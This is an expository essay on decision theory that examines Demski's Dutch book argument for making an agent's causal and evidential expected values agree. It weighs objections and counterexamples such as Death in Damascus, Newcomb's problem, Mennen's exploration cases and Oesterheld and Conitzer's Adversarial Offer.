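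Schwarz replies that she need not keep thinking so. If she decides not to press, she becomes confident that the predictor foresaw this, and she can expect to win $0.50. This is the best stable state, so a causal decision theorist who always settles on the best stable state avoids the loss. The man in Damascus can't escape this way, because whichever city he decides on, the other then looks better.

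### Why the bets have to come earlier

A commenter called Diffractor doubted that Demski's first scheme would work for every gap between the two values. Diffractor assigned values to the example of the agent that goes right only if a cosmic ray has damaged it. Going left is worth 0, going right is worth −10, and being hit by a ray is worth −1,000, so cdt(right) is −10 and edt(right) is about −1,010. To exploit this gap, the bookmaker needs the agent to go right, so he offers a bet that costs 1 and pays 12 if it goes right and no ray has hit it. For a healthy agent, going right with the bet is worth −10 − 1 + 12 = 1, which is more than going left, so it will go right on purpose. Going right is then no longer a sign of damage, which closes the gap.

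Demski's answer was to sell the bet before the choice, so that the bookmaker no longer has to tempt the agent to go right. Suppose a ray has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting the agent. Beforehand, the bookmaker charges one millionth of a unit of utility for a bet that pays 2 if a ray hits the agent and it goes right. The agent expects about two millionths from this bet, so it buys. During the choice, the bookmaker offers a tenth of a millionth to take the bet back. An agent that is about to go left expects nothing more from the bet, so it sells, for a net loss of nine tenths of a millionth.

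This version is still flawed because, when the agent considers going right, its counterfactuals leave the chance of a ray at one in a million. The agent then values the bet at two millionths and would rather keep it. The bookmaker needs a bet that the agent values at zero during the choice, whichever act it is considering. In *When is CDT Dutch-Bookable?* (2019), Demski asked other researchers what assumptions a general theorem would need and where it would fail. He published a suitable bet the following year.

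### The revised argument

Take any decision, and any act *a* that the agent gives a nonzero probability and for which cdt(a) and edt(a) differ. Let U be the agent's utility from the original decision, not counting bets. Just before the choice, the bookmaker offers the agent a certificate at a price of 2*d*, where *d* is a small positive amount. If the agent does *a*, the certificate pays

(cdt(a) − U) · *s*,

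where *s* is +1 if cdt(a) is greater than edt(a) and −1 if it is smaller. If the agent does anything else, the certificate pays nothing. Here cdt(a) is a fixed number that the bookmaker writes on the certificate, and a negative payment means that the agent owes him money. In effect, the certificate is a bet that cdt(a) is wrong, in the direction that the agent's own conditional probabilities suggest.

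Before the choice, the agent values the certificate as it would value a bet on the weather. It will do *a* with probability P(a), and if it does, it expects U to be edt(a). So the certificate is worth

P(a) · (cdt(a) − edt(a)) · *s* = P(a) · |cdt(a) − edt(a)|.

Multiplying by *s* makes the difference positive, and P(a) is positive by assumption. The bookmaker can therefore choose *d* so that 2*d* is less than this amount, and the agent buys.

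During the choice, the bookmaker offers to buy the certificate back for *d*, so the agent can now combine each original act with either keeping the certificate or selling it. When the agent evaluates *a* using its counterfactuals, it expects a utility of cdt(a), so it expects the certificate to pay (cdt(a) − cdt(a)) · *s* = 0. The certificate also pays nothing if the agent chooses any other act. The agent therefore prefers to sell the certificate for *d* no matter which act it chooses.

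The agent has now paid 2*d* and received *d*. It no longer holds the certificate, so its loss of *d* doesn't depend on how the original decision turns out. The derivation assumes that adding the bets doesn't change the agent's probabilities or counterfactuals, which a critic may dispute.

An agent with foresight could still refuse to pay 2*d* for a certificate it expects to sell for *d*. The remedy from Demski's first scheme also works here. Suppose that during the choice, the bookmaker offers the agent *d* for promising to pay whatever such a certificate would pay, whether or not the agent bought one earlier. The agent will accept, because its counterfactuals imply that the promise costs nothing. Before the choice, it can foresee that it will accept, and it expects the promise to cost P(a) · |cdt(a) − edt(a)|, which is more than 2*d*. If it buys a certificate for 2*d*, the certificate and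 the promise cancel. So it knowingly accepts a certain loss of *d* to avoid the larger expected loss from making the promise without a certificate.

### The certificate in Damascus

Suppose the man is undecided, with *q* = ½, and let *a* be going to Aleppo. Then cdt(a) = 5, edt(a) = 0 and *s* = +1. If he goes to Aleppo, the certificate pays him (or his heirs, whose welfare he cares about) 5 if he dies, and he owes 5 if he survives. If he stays in Damascus, it is void. Before the choice, he is sure that going to Aleppo would mean dying there, so the certificate is worth ½ × 5 = 2.5 to him. He buys it for 2, which makes *d* equal to 1. During the choice, he thinks he would be as likely to survive in Aleppo as to die there, so he values the certificate at ½ × 5 − ½ × 5 = 0. He sells it for 1, losing 1 for certain.

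The next table gives the value of each of his four options after he has paid 2 for the certificate:

| Option | Value by his counterfactuals | Value given that he takes it |
|---|---|---|
| Aleppo, keep the certificate | 3 | 3 |
| Aleppo, sell it | 4 | −1 |
| Damascus, keep it | 3 | −2 |
| Damascus, sell it | 4 | −1 |

The first row is the same in both columns because the certificate works as insurance. If he goes to Aleppo and keeps it, it makes up the difference between his actual utility and 5, so after paying 2 for it he is sure to have 3. He sells the insurance for 1 because he judges from his counterfactuals that Aleppo is already worth 5 without it.

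When cdt(a) is too low, the certificate pays off if the outcome is better than the agent's counterfactual estimate. In Newcomb's problem with a 99% reliable predictor, a classical agent who is equally likely to take one box or both assigns one-boxing a causal value of 500,000 and an evidential value of 990,000. The certificate for one-boxing pays U − 500,000. To the agent, it is worth ½ × 490,000 = 245,000 before the choice and nothing during the choice. A bookmaker could sell it to the agent for 200,000 before the choice and buy it back for 100,000 during the choice. He couldn't sell such a certificate to a functional decision theorist, whose counterfactual value for one-boxing is also 990,000.

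But a bookmaker could exploit an agent in the smoking lesion problem. Suppose she knows nothing of her urges and thinks she is 50% likely to smoke. Smoking then has a counterfactual value of −40 and an evidential value of −64, whether her counterfactuals are classical or functional. The values differ by 24, so the certificate for smoking is worth ½ × 24 = 12 to her beforehand. An agent is protected if her two values are equal, because the certificate is then worth zero before the choice as well, and the bookmaker can't sell it at any positive price.

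### Does the bookmaker need inside information?

A bookmaker who has already seen the race can take money from anyone, so losing to him doesn't make his customers irrational. Demski's bookmaker may seem to have the same kind of advantage, because he seems to profit from the agent's uncertainty about what it will do, as if he could foresee the choice.

The bookmaker can't know in advance what the agent will do, and he doesn't need to, because the agent will want to sell the certificate whether it does *a* or something else, though for different reasons. To write the certificate and set the price, he needs only cdt(a), edt(a) and P(a), all of which the agent knows, since they are its own valuations and probability. In the rain example, too, the bookmaker needed only his customer's prices. Death's appointment book contains information that the man lacks, but the bookmaker never looks at it.

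Oesterheld and Conitzer faced a more serious form of this objection. Oesterheld had corresponded with Demski about the first scheme while working on similar ideas, and later published a separate argument with Conitzer in a philosophy journal. In their Adversarial Offer, a seller has two boxes, priced at $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer wouldn't buy. Her predictions are right 75% of the time, so a buyer who takes a box should expect 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25.

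A causal decision theorist buys a box anyway. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities that she predicted he would buy nothing, the first box or the second box. The first box contains money with probability p₀ + p₂ and the second with probability p₀ + p₁. These probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one is ½ or more, and the causal value of buying that box is at least ½ × $3 − $1 = $0.50.

So far, the buyer loses only on average. To make the loss certain, Oesterheld and Conitzer let him opt out. On Monday, after the seller has made her prediction, she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer knows that he will otherwise buy a box on Tuesday. On Monday he treats that purchase like any other uncertain event and expects to lose $0.25 on it, so he pays the $0.20. He could have kept all his money by refusing both offers. He pays to prevent his own later decision, like the agent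 that buys a certificate to cancel its own later promise.

Here the seller knows something the buyer doesn't, because she made the prediction. Oesterheld and Conitzer solve this by having someone else predict the choice, fill the boxes and hand them over. The seller never looks inside, so she knows no more about the contents than the buyer does, and the buyer still pays.

A commenter on Demski's question suggested a version without a predictor, in which many causal agents each choose between "Sensible", which earns $1, and "Exceptional", which earns nothing. Everyone who chose the majority option then loses $2, and everyone in the minority gains $2. An agent that expects the others to be sensible thinks it can make $2 by being exceptional. But if all the agents reason this way, they will all choose "Exceptional" and lose $2 each. The organiser only needs good reason to think that the agents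 will all choose the same option.

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's example, the buyer knows all the rules in advance, and nobody has to add further bets to his decision. However, the example covers only one kind of dilemma. Demski's argument applies wherever the two values differ, but it assumes that the bookmaker can add bets without changing anything else.

### Unlikely acts cost less

Before the choice, the agent will pay at most P(a) · |cdt(a) − edt(a)| for the certificate, so it can't lose more than that. With prices of 2*d* and *d*, it loses less than half that maximum, but a bookmaker who buys the certificate back for almost nothing can take nearly the full amount. For a fixed difference between the two values, the maximum loss is proportional to the probability of the act.

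The loss can shrink even when the gap grows. If the agent in Newcomb's problem gives one-boxing a probability of 0.01 instead of ½, its counterfactual value for one-boxing falls to 19,800 and the gap widens from 490,000 to 970,200. But the certificate's value beforehand falls from 245,000 to 9,702.

Demski says that the two values should agree for every act with nonzero probability, but also that gaps between them become more tolerable as acts become less likely. The first claim applies the traditional standard, by which any guaranteed loss is irrational, however small, while the second follows logical induction, which allows limited guaranteed losses. Demski suggests that a decision theory modeled on logical induction might let an agent keep larger gaps, and keep them longer, for unlikely acts.

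### Why agreement and not evidential value?

The revised argument shows that the two values must not differ, but not which one should change. In Death in Damascus, the man can't sensibly change the evidential value. Raising edt(Aleppo) from 0 to 5 would mean believing that half of the people who go to Aleppo in his position survive, and he knows that none do. He has to lower the counterfactual value instead. *A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) uses the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, about memory loss and self-location, to construct a different Dutch book. Its diagnosis is that causal decision theory goes wrong by letting outcomes the agent knows to be impossible influence the decision. This also fits Death in Damascus, where the man's 5 comes entirely from the possibility of going to Aleppo and surviving, which he knows won't happen.

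If Death couldn't foresee the man's choice any better than the man could, the evidential value of each city would be 5, the same as its causal value. The bookmaker would then have no difference to exploit.

In 2019 Demski concluded from his first scheme that counterfactuals must take account of logical correlations, such as the correlation between an act and an accurate prediction of it. An agent can meet this requirement without giving up counterfactuals. The bookmaker exploits a difference between the agent's two values, regardless of how the agent calculated them. An agent that calculates its counterfactuals separately and gets the evidential values is therefore as safe from him as one that uses only conditional probabilities.

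Demski had once treated the equality of the two values as a reason to prefer evidential decision theory, since it reaches the same values more simply. By 2020 he had two reasons against that preference. One was Troll Bridge, which an agent can get right if it keeps its counterfactuals separate from its conditional probabilities but equal to them. The other was that counterfactual values are more general, since an agent can have one for an act that it is certain it won't perform. The evidential value of such an act is undefined, and the agent won't pay anything for a certificate on it.

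## Does the argument apply to an agent that knows what it will do?

Demski's argument doesn't apply to an act that the agent is certain it won't perform, because edt(a) is then undefined and the certificate is worthless. A classical causal decision theorist might therefore try to escape the bookmaker by arguing that a rational agent already knows what it will do. The agent knows how it values each act and that it will choose the act with the highest value, so it should give that act probability one and every other act probability zero.

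### The act the agent is sure of

The causal and evidential expected values must still agree for an act *a* that the agent is sure it will do. Since P(a) = 1, supposing that the agent does *a* adds nothing to what it already believes, so P(X | do(a)) should equal P(X) for every claim X. Conditioning on *a* also leaves P(X) unchanged.

An agent that is certain it will take both boxes passes this test easily. Facing the 99% reliable predictor, it is 1% sure that the opaque box is full, so its counterfactual and evidential values for taking both boxes are both 11,000. For taking one box, its counterfactual value is 10,000 and its evidential value is undefined. A functional decision theorist would agree about the 11,000 but replace the 10,000 with 990,000. No bet can settle that dispute, because a bet on one-boxing is void whenever the agent takes both boxes. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*,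 Demski likewise finds that in a repeated version of the problem, physical and logical counterfactuals agree closely about the agent's choice whenever it is predictable, and differ only about the alternative.

Certainty doesn't help in Death in Damascus. Suppose the man is sure he will go to Aleppo. His evidential and counterfactual values for Aleppo are then both 0, but his counterfactual value for Damascus is 10, so he would rather stay. If he is sure he will stay, he would rather go. His two values match only when he is certain, and then he expects to do the act he considers worse. His only stable belief is that he is equally likely to go to either city, and with that belief the two values differ. Demski concludes that a classical theorist who accepts agreement only for the act actually taken has given up the classical behaviour in this problem.

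A commenter on *Dutch-Booking CDT* suggested that the causal agent might instead never finish deciding. Each time it is about to choose a city, it notices, updates its beliefs and reconsiders. Such an agent would never complete the bookmaker's trades, but it would still be in Damascus the next day without having decided to stay.

### Why an agent might be unsure of its own act

To apply the argument more widely, Demski needs a reason for agents to give several acts nonzero probability. For a long time he relied on exploration, as in his theorem about mixed strategies. Exploration makes sense for a gambler trying out slot machines, because she can use what she learns in later rounds. In a single decision it serves only to make an expected value well defined, and it can be disastrous. Demski points out that an agent that must try everything will eventually press a button that destroys the world.

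Exploration may also give the agent a different value from the one it needs. *An environment for studying counterfactuals* notes that exploration fails when predictors can't tell that the agent is exploring. If an agent intends to take both boxes but takes only the opaque one on a random 1% of rounds, and the predictor sees only the intention, the opaque box will usually be empty on the exploratory rounds too. The agent's evidential value for one-boxing will then be low, which is correct for one-boxing by accident but is little guide to the value of one-boxing on purpose. *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* adds that conditional values can be nonsensical for an act the agent almost certainly won't take.

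Demski now thinks the chicken rule is a weaker and therefore safer assumption. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* makes this rule the first step of an agent's algorithm. The agent has a device for checking whether a formal system can prove a statement. If the system proves that the agent won't do some act, the agent does that act. Otherwise, it looks for proofs of how much each act would earn and chooses the best act. If the system proves only truths, it never proves that the agent won't do *a*, because the agent would then do *a* and make the theorem false. In the five-and-ten problem, this stops the agent from proving that it won't take the $10 bill and concluding from that alone that taking it would earn nothing.

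Demski gets from proofs to probabilities by adding a principle of non-dogmatism, under which an agent should give probability zero only to what it has logically refuted. An agent that follows the chicken rule can't refute any of its acts, so each act keeps some probability. But the rule works by deliberately limiting the agent's self-knowledge. It is also dangerous if the formal system is inconsistent, because the system would then prove that the agent won't do something terrible, and the rule would make the agent do it.

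Exploration and the chicken rule don't work everywhere either. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can see into both boxes. A perfect predictor fills the large box only if a simulation of the agent, looking at two full boxes, takes the large one alone. An agent that sees a full large box and trusts what it sees can infer that it will take only that box, so two-boxing has probability zero even if the agent has a policy of exploring. (In *CDT=EDT=UDT*, Demski writes "one-boxing" here, which must be a slip.) If the agent explores by refusing any act it is too confident it will take, it has to take both boxes because it is so confident it won't, which Demski calls a really weird reason to do so.

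He also suggests that agents should have a sense of freedom, and that nobody knows enough about a decision she hasn't made yet to rule out an option completely. This is plausible for close decisions. But most people are certain that they won't set fire to their homes this evening, and that certainty doesn't make them less free. A sense of freedom also doesn't determine how much probability the agent should give each act, and the bookmaker's profit depends on that probability.

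The best reason for an agent to be uncertain about what it will do is limited computing power, because this needs no special rule built into the agent. Demski and Garrabrant observe that the leading theories of rational agency place the agent outside its environment and require it to be larger than the environment. A real agent is a small part of the world it reasons about, and it may have to finish running its own code to learn what it will do. A logical inductor is uncertain of its own estimates, so it usually can't tell in advance which act it will rate highest.

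Sometimes more computing power wouldn't help the agent predict itself either. Demski imagines an offer of $100 minus an amount that depends on how strongly the agent expected its own act. The agent does best by doing whatever it least expects, so it can't settle on a confident prediction. But in an easy decision, such as choosing between $5 and $10, an agent can often predict itself almost perfectly, so its limited computing power leaves very little uncertainty for the bookmaker to exploit.

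### Mennen's objection

Alex Mennen, commenting on Demski's revised argument, thought it would fail once someone specified where the nonzero probabilities came from. He began with an agent that must give every act at least a small probability ε and chooses only which act gets the rest.

Suppose a classical agent in Newcomb's problem intends to take both boxes but explores by taking one box 1% of the time, and the predictor foresees these exploratory acts with his usual 99% reliability. One-boxing then has a counterfactual value of 19,800 and an evidential value of 990,000, so the certificate for one-boxing is worth 9,702 before the agent chooses. The agent buys it for 2,000. When it chooses, its best option is to take both boxes and sell the certificate back for 1,000.

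In 99% of cases, the agent does this and loses 1,000. In the other 1%, it takes one box while still holding the certificate, which pays 970,200 on average. The agent therefore expects to gain 0.01 × (970,200 − 2,000) − 0.99 × 1,000 = 8,692. The bookmaker gets back only certificates that would have paid nothing. The agent has bought insurance that it usually doesn't need, which isn't a guaranteed loss.

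Mennen then let the agent decide in advance whether to sell the certificate if exploration makes it take one box, and argued that it would keep the certificate. The counterfactual value of 19,800 is what the agent expects if it *intends* to take one box, but it intends to take both. If exploration overrides that intention, the box is probably full, so the certificate is worth 970,200 and the agent shouldn't sell it for 1,000. A classical theorist could build this into the theory by treating the intention as the act and the exploration as part of the environment.

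Mennen's remaining case concerns an agent that is unsure what it will do only because it expects new information before it acts. Suppose a woman thinks rain is 50% likely and will hear a perfect forecast before she leaves home. With an umbrella, a wet day is worth 4 to her and a dry day 8. Without one, a wet day is worth 0 and a dry day 10. She will take the umbrella if and only if the forecast is rain. Before she hears it, the evidential value of taking the umbrella is 4, because taking it would mean rain was coming. The counterfactual value is 6, the average of 4 and 8.

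A certificate that pays 6 − U if she takes the umbrella is worth ½ × 2 = 1 to her before the forecast, so she would buy it for 0.5. If the forecast is dry, she leaves the umbrella behind and sells the certificate back for 0.25. If the forecast is rain, her counterfactual value for the umbrella falls to 4, so the certificate is worth 2 and she keeps it. The bookmaker could instead base the payout on her counterfactual value at the time she acts. By then she will know what she is about to do, and the two values will agree for that act. She can foresee that this certificate will never pay anything, so she won't buy it.

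Demski accepted that his argument doesn't apply to an agent that knows its act by the time it chooses. He meant it to cover acts that still have some probability immediately before the decision, and the woman with the forecast has no doubt left by then. On exploration, he replied that causal decision theory is a norm, so it must also give good advice to agents that explore: "The agent isn't dutch-booked, but CDT recommends a dutch book." Classical theorists have little basis for rejecting this test, since they defend the smoking lesion problem by saying that their advice covers people who don't already follow it.

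This reply works against a theorist who gives one-boxing the same counterfactual value whether the agent chose it or exploration caused it, but not against one who evaluates intentions and tells the agent to keep its certificate in case it explores. Demski said he would need to think again before answering all of Mennen's points.

An agent with limited computing power is a better example for Demski, because its uncertainty comes from unfinished thinking. Whatever it does will be what it intended, so it has no exploratory acts to insure against. Mennen could still object that finishing a calculation gives the agent new information. To avoid this objection, the bookmaker would have to make his two offers so close together that the agent's values don't change in between.

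### Bets on an act of probability zero

If some theory supplies an evidential value for an act the agent has ruled out, Demski tries to run his trades in reverse. The bookmaker pays the agent to accept a certificate and later charges the agent to cancel it.

The agent is certain it will take both boxes, and its counterfactual value for one-boxing is 10,000. Suppose the theory fills in an evidential value of 990,000 for one-boxing. The bookmaker offers the agent 1 to accept a certificate that pays U − 990,000 if it takes one box. The certificate is fair by the evidential value, so the agent accepts. During the choice, the bookmaker offers to cancel the certificate for 2. By the agent's counterfactuals, the certificate would cost it 980,000 if it took one box, so it would pay to cancel if it were going to one-box. But it takes both boxes, so the certificate is void and the agent keeps the bookmaker's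 1. The bookmaker could profit only if the agent took one box, which the agent was certain it wouldn't do.

So there is no Dutch book. Demski can still show that, if we compare only these two options, the agent would rather take one box and pay to cancel, for a net loss of 1 on the trades, than take one box and keep the certificate. He considers this moderately damning. But it is weak evidence, because an agent that is certain it won't do *a* will accept almost any bet on *a* if paid a penny, even a ruinous one. It would then prefer cancelling the bet to doing *a* with the bet in force, even if its causal and evidential expected values for *a* agreed. The result counts against disagreement between those values only if the bet is fair by the evidential value, so we need to know where that value comes from.

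### Conditional values as limits

Jessica Taylor proposed a source for the missing values in *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles*. An evidential agent can also go wrong in the five-and-ten problem if it is certain it will take the $5 and believes that taking the $10 would earn it nothing. Taylor noticed that if the agent gives any positive probability ε to taking the $10, its conditional expectation is 10ε/ε = 10. The limit as ε approaches zero is therefore also 10, even though the formula gives 0/0 at zero.

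To make this work for agents that reason about themselves, Taylor gives a finite set of programs access to a "conditional oracle", a device that compares conditional probabilities. The agent asks whether it is more likely to win given one act or given the other, and takes the act with the better chance. But the correct answer depends on what the agent does, which in turn depends on the oracle's answer. Taylor lets the oracle answer at random and looks for a probability distribution over its answers that is accurate about the behaviour those answers produce.

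In the five-and-ten problem, the agent asks about conditional probabilities. If an act has probability zero, any answer about it would count as accurate. The conditional probabilities are all defined if every possible set of answers has positive probability, so Taylor requires the answers to be limits of accurate answers about distributions that meet this condition, or averages of such limits. She uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to prove that a suitable distribution always exists.

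In Taylor's version of the five-and-ten problem, taking the $10 counts as winning and taking the $5 as losing. Whenever both acts have some probability, the agent is certain to win if it takes the $10 and certain to lose if it takes the $5, so an accurate oracle always favours the $10. This remains true in the limit, so her agent takes the $10 with probability one, without exploring, and still has a sensible conditional value for the $5. She compares her approach to trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, a game-theory standard that requires strategies to make sense even if players have a small chance of making mistakes.

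In *A rationality condition for CDT is that it equal EDT part 1*, Demski at first worried that a construction from limits was too artificial to be part of rationality. He changed his mind because philosophers already use something similar. Karl Popper's axioms treat conditional probability as basic, so an agent can condition on an event of probability zero. Demski thought the axioms amount to allowing infinitesimal probabilities, though he hadn't worked out the details. Defining conditional values as limits let him drop the requirement that each act have a minimum probability from his theorem about causal graphs. He still needed his other conditions, including implementability.

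Demski also uses Taylor's method to separate the five-and-ten problem from what he calls the Scary Door problem. In the Scary Door problem, red doors may conceal monsters that would destroy the universe, and the agent can find out only by opening one. Taylor's agent can work out that $10 is better than $5 without ever taking the $5, but it can't learn what is behind the doors by taking limits.

The method has other gaps. Taylor extended it to three acts by splitting the agent into two parts. The first part could take one act or let the second choose between the other two. She initially thought the first part would never wrongly refuse to hand over control, then added a correction saying that it can. She also warned, in response to Demski, that the limits guarantee that conditional values exist but not that agents behave sanely in the situations they describe, because the agent may do anything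 with a very small probability.

In Newcomb's problem, the limiting value of one-boxing depends on what the predictor can foresee. If he predicts even the agent's rarest departures from two-boxing with 99% reliability, the value is 990,000. If he sees only the agent's intention to take both boxes, the opaque box is 1% likely to be full whatever the agent does, and the value is 10,000, the same as the classical counterfactual value.

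Demski acknowledged that he still had no argument that counterfactual values must equal these limits for acts the agent never takes. He suggested defining a causal agent, too, as the limit of agents that give every act some probability, because his earlier arguments would then apply to each agent in the sequence. But he admitted that this would be persuasive only if someone gave a reason for defining a causal agent that way.

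## Is it irrational to lose money to such bets?

If an agent is still unsure what it will do just before it chooses, Demski's bookmaker can take a small amount of money from it. But accepting a certain loss isn't always irrational. Someone who breaks an ankle before a skiing holiday may sensibly cancel and lose the deposit. Causal decision theorists can argue that their agent's loss is no more irrational than that.

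### Beliefs, choices and changes of mind

One defence is that causal decision theory is only a rule for choosing and doesn't govern beliefs. In Death in Damascus, the man believes throughout that he will die. He values each city at 5 because he is weighing his options by the theory's rule, not because he predicts an even chance of survival, so the bookmaker hasn't caught him in a contradiction.

This may be true of his beliefs, but he still loses money. The bookmaker makes the second offer during the choice, so the man decides whether to sell the certificate as part of that choice, using the theory's rule. For the first offer, Demski needs only the usual assumption that a rational agent bets according to its beliefs. If nothing is wrong with the man's beliefs and he still buys something for 2 and sells it for 1, the rule must be at fault.

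A second defence is that the agent has good reason to change its mind between the two offers. When it considers going to Aleppo, it supposes that it goes there, which might justify reassessing the certificate. Demski answers that supposing isn't learning, and that the agent gets no new information between the offers. He adds that even new information wouldn't excuse the sale, because the agent sells the certificate whichever act it considers. Similarly, a woman who has bet on a horse may have good reason to sell her ticket at a loss after an unfavourable tip. But if she knew in advance that she would sell at a loss after any tip, favourable or not, she shouldn't have bought the ticket.

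Some philosophers doubt that every Dutch book reveals a fault. Mahtani, in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, counts an agent as incoherent only if it would accept as fair a set of bets that loses under any interpretation of the claims involved. The usual Dutch book arguments for the laws of probability pass this test, but the one for Reflection fails. Reflection says roughly that an agent's present probabilities should match those it expects to have later. Demski's bookmaker buys back the certificate he sold, so the agent loses *d* however we interpret its claims. But the agent makes the two trades at different times, and Mahtani leaves open whether a Dutch book can justify even the standard rule for updating beliefs over time.

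### When a bet changes the act

Demski assumes that the bookmaker can add bets without changing how likely each act is. This assumption can fail, because a bet on an agent's own act can give the agent a reason to do it. In Diffractor's cosmic-ray example, the healthy agent would go right on purpose to win its bet.

Demski addressed this in *Dutch-Booking CDT* by keeping the bets smaller than the difference in utility between the acts. If the bookmaker divides the payout and both prices by a thousand, his profit is smaller but just as certain. Demski conceded that small stakes may not always be enough. If two acts are exactly tied, for example, any bonus can decide between them.

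The revised certificate passes this test in the cosmic-ray case. Suppose again that a ray has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting the agent, and that only a damaged agent goes right. With Diffractor's payoffs of −10 for going right and −1,000 for being hit by a ray, the evidential value of going right is −1,010. The counterfactual value is −10.001, which includes the small chance of a ray.

The certificate pays −10.001 − U if the agent goes right. This is almost 1,000 if a ray has hit the agent, and otherwise the agent owes 0.001. Before the choice, the certificate is worth about 0.001, so the bookmaker can sell it to the agent for 0.0006. During the choice, he offers to buy it back for 0.0003. According to the agent's counterfactuals, the certificate is worthless whichever act it chooses, so the agent sells. The agent still prefers left to right by 10.

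The repair therefore answers the objection that the bets change the act. But the loss is certain only if a damaged agent also sells the certificate, and it may not complete that second trade. A healthy agent goes left, sells the certificate and loses 0.0003. If a ray makes the agent go right while it still holds the certificate, it collects almost 1,000. Averaged over both cases, the agent gains about 0.0007, because it has in effect bought cheap insurance against cosmic rays.

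Mennen raised the same problem about exploration. Reducing the stakes doesn't help, because the insurance is just as good a bargain when the stakes are a thousand times smaller. So Demski's repair works only if the agent cannot fail to do what it decides. The Damascus case meets this condition, since the man goes to whichever city he decides on.

A critic could still object that the ordinary rules for betting don't apply to one's own acts. Demski replies by imagining an imp that sits on the agent's shoulder and predicts the agent's acts without influencing them. The usual Dutch book arguments apply to the imp's probabilities, which suggests they should apply to the agent's too. But the imp never has to choose an act, so the bookmaker can't make it the second offer. Demski accepts this and treats the imp as an aid to intuition. He also points out that people bet on elections in which they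 vote, and that nobody has proposed different probability laws for events a bettor can influence.

### A purchase instead of a side bet

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's Adversarial Offer, the purchase is itself the decision, so no bet has to be added. If the seller's predictions are 75% accurate, a buyer who follows causal decision theory loses $0.25 on average, or, if given the option on Monday, pays $0.20 to avoid Tuesday's sale.

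The seller only has to predict slightly better than chance, so the bet doesn't require the high accuracy that a defender might doubt. Suppose she is right 51% of the time and puts $2.02, instead of $3, in each box she expects him not to buy. At least one box then has a causal value of ½ × $2.02 − $1 = $0.01 or more. The buyer's actual expectation is 0.49 × $2.02 − $1, a loss of about a cent.

The buyer could toss a coin that the seller can't predict. But under causal decision theory he never strictly prefers to do so, so he can follow the theory and still be predictable. The seller could also watch for coins and empty both boxes if she sees one. Tossing a coin would then cause the boxes to be empty, so a buyer who follows causal decision theory would avoid it.

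Another reply is that the Monday payment shows only that the theory's recommendations change over time, which is true of both theories. In Newcomb's problem, a causal agent would pay to commit to taking one box before the predictor examines her, but would take both boxes afterward. If both boxes were transparent, an evidential agent would also pay to commit to taking one box before she looked, but would take both afterward.

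Oesterheld and Conitzer think these reversals are defensible because, in between, the causal agent loses her influence over the prediction and the evidential agent sees the money. Nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday, since the seller made her prediction on Sunday and the buyer learns nothing new. His view of the purchase changes only because it is a future event on Monday and his present choice on Tuesday. The same is true of an agent between the two offers in Demski's argument.

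Oesterheld and Conitzer call the Adversarial Offer a "devastating counterexample" to orthodox causal decision theory. They conclude that its defenders must change it substantially, perhaps by giving up the principle that supports two-boxing. Demski is more lenient in that he lets an agent keep its counterfactuals if the expected values they produce match its conditional expectations. But his objection is also broader, because it applies to theories that the Adversarial Offer doesn't count against. For example, a functional decision theorist declines both boxes in the Adversarial Offer, yet her counterfactual and conditional expected values still differ in the smoking lesion problem.

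Oesterheld and Conitzer also suggest a way for the buyer to avoid the loss without giving up two-boxing. He could use several probability distributions and judge each option by the one that gives it the lowest expected value. Each box is probably empty according to at least one distribution, so he buys neither. In Newcomb's problem he still takes both boxes, because this earns $1,000 more under every distribution. He also has no single counterfactual value for a box, so Demski's requirement would need restating before it could apply to him.

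### Are later choices like someone else's?

Arif Ahmed, who devised Psycho Insurance, used similar cases to attack the main argument for two-boxing, which says that an agent shouldn't choose an act if she knows that an identifiable alternative would leave her better off. Ahmed thinks that anyone who accepts this rule for single acts should also accept it for sequences of acts, and that causal decision theorists break the rule for sequences.

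Spencer's *An argument against causal decision theory* gives a two-stage version of Ahmed's case. First the agent takes either an opaque box alone or the opaque box and a transparent box containing $10. The opaque box contains $50 if a reliable predictor expected her to take it alone, and a $50 debt if he expected her to take both. Then, before looking inside, she must bet on whether he was right. Betting that he was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that he was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

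| Plan | Opaque box contains $50 | Opaque box contains a $50 debt |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box, bet he was right | 75 | −125 |
| Take one box, bet he was wrong | 25 | 25 |
| Take both, bet he was right | −15 | −15 |
| Take both, bet he was wrong | 135 | −65 |

At the second stage, any sensible agent bets that the predictor was right. She can foresee this at the first stage, so she compares only the first and third plans. If she thinks $50 and a debt are equally likely, the first plan is worth −25 to her and the third −15. She takes both boxes and loses $15 for certain, although the second plan would have earned her $25 for certain.

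Schwarz would question the even odds, as he did in his reply to Psycho Insurance. If the agent decides to take one box, she will expect to find $50 in it and will still think her decision is best, so this state is stable. With a 90% reliable predictor, it is worth $55, so a causal agent who settles on the best stable state avoids the loss. But she still breaks Ahmed's rule for sequences, because taking both boxes and betting that the predictor was wrong would have earned $60 more whatever the opaque box contained.

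In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, Schwarz rejects the rule. He argues that an agent controls only her present choice and should treat her later choices like another person's. Two people who both defect in a prisoner's dilemma would each have done better if both had cooperated, but neither could bring this about alone. In *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, he describes a game in which two causal agents always lose $5 each, while two evidential agents gain $5 each on average, and he still thinks the causal choice is right.

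He also points out in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT* that the power to choose a whole plan can be a disadvantage, because a predictor may leave less money for agents who have it. In one of his examples, a causal agent who makes her two choices separately can settle on one-boxing and expect a full box. If she could fix both choices at once, her only stable plan would include a coin toss, and the box would be as likely to be empty as full.

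The philosopher Dmitri Gallow gave a case that is harder for this defence to handle in a comment on the same post. An agent picks one of three boxes, A, B or C. She can then keep it or pay $60 to swap it for the next box, where B follows A, C follows B and A follows C. A perfect predictor has foreseen which box she will end up with and has put nothing in it, $100 in the next box and an invoice for $100 in the remaining one.

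Suppose she is holding A and gives probability *x* to keeping it. Keeping A has a causal value of 100*x* − 100, and exchanging it for B has a causal value of 100*x* − 60. Exchanging is better by $40 whatever *x* is. So she always pays $60 and ends up with an empty box, when she could have kept her first box and lost nothing.

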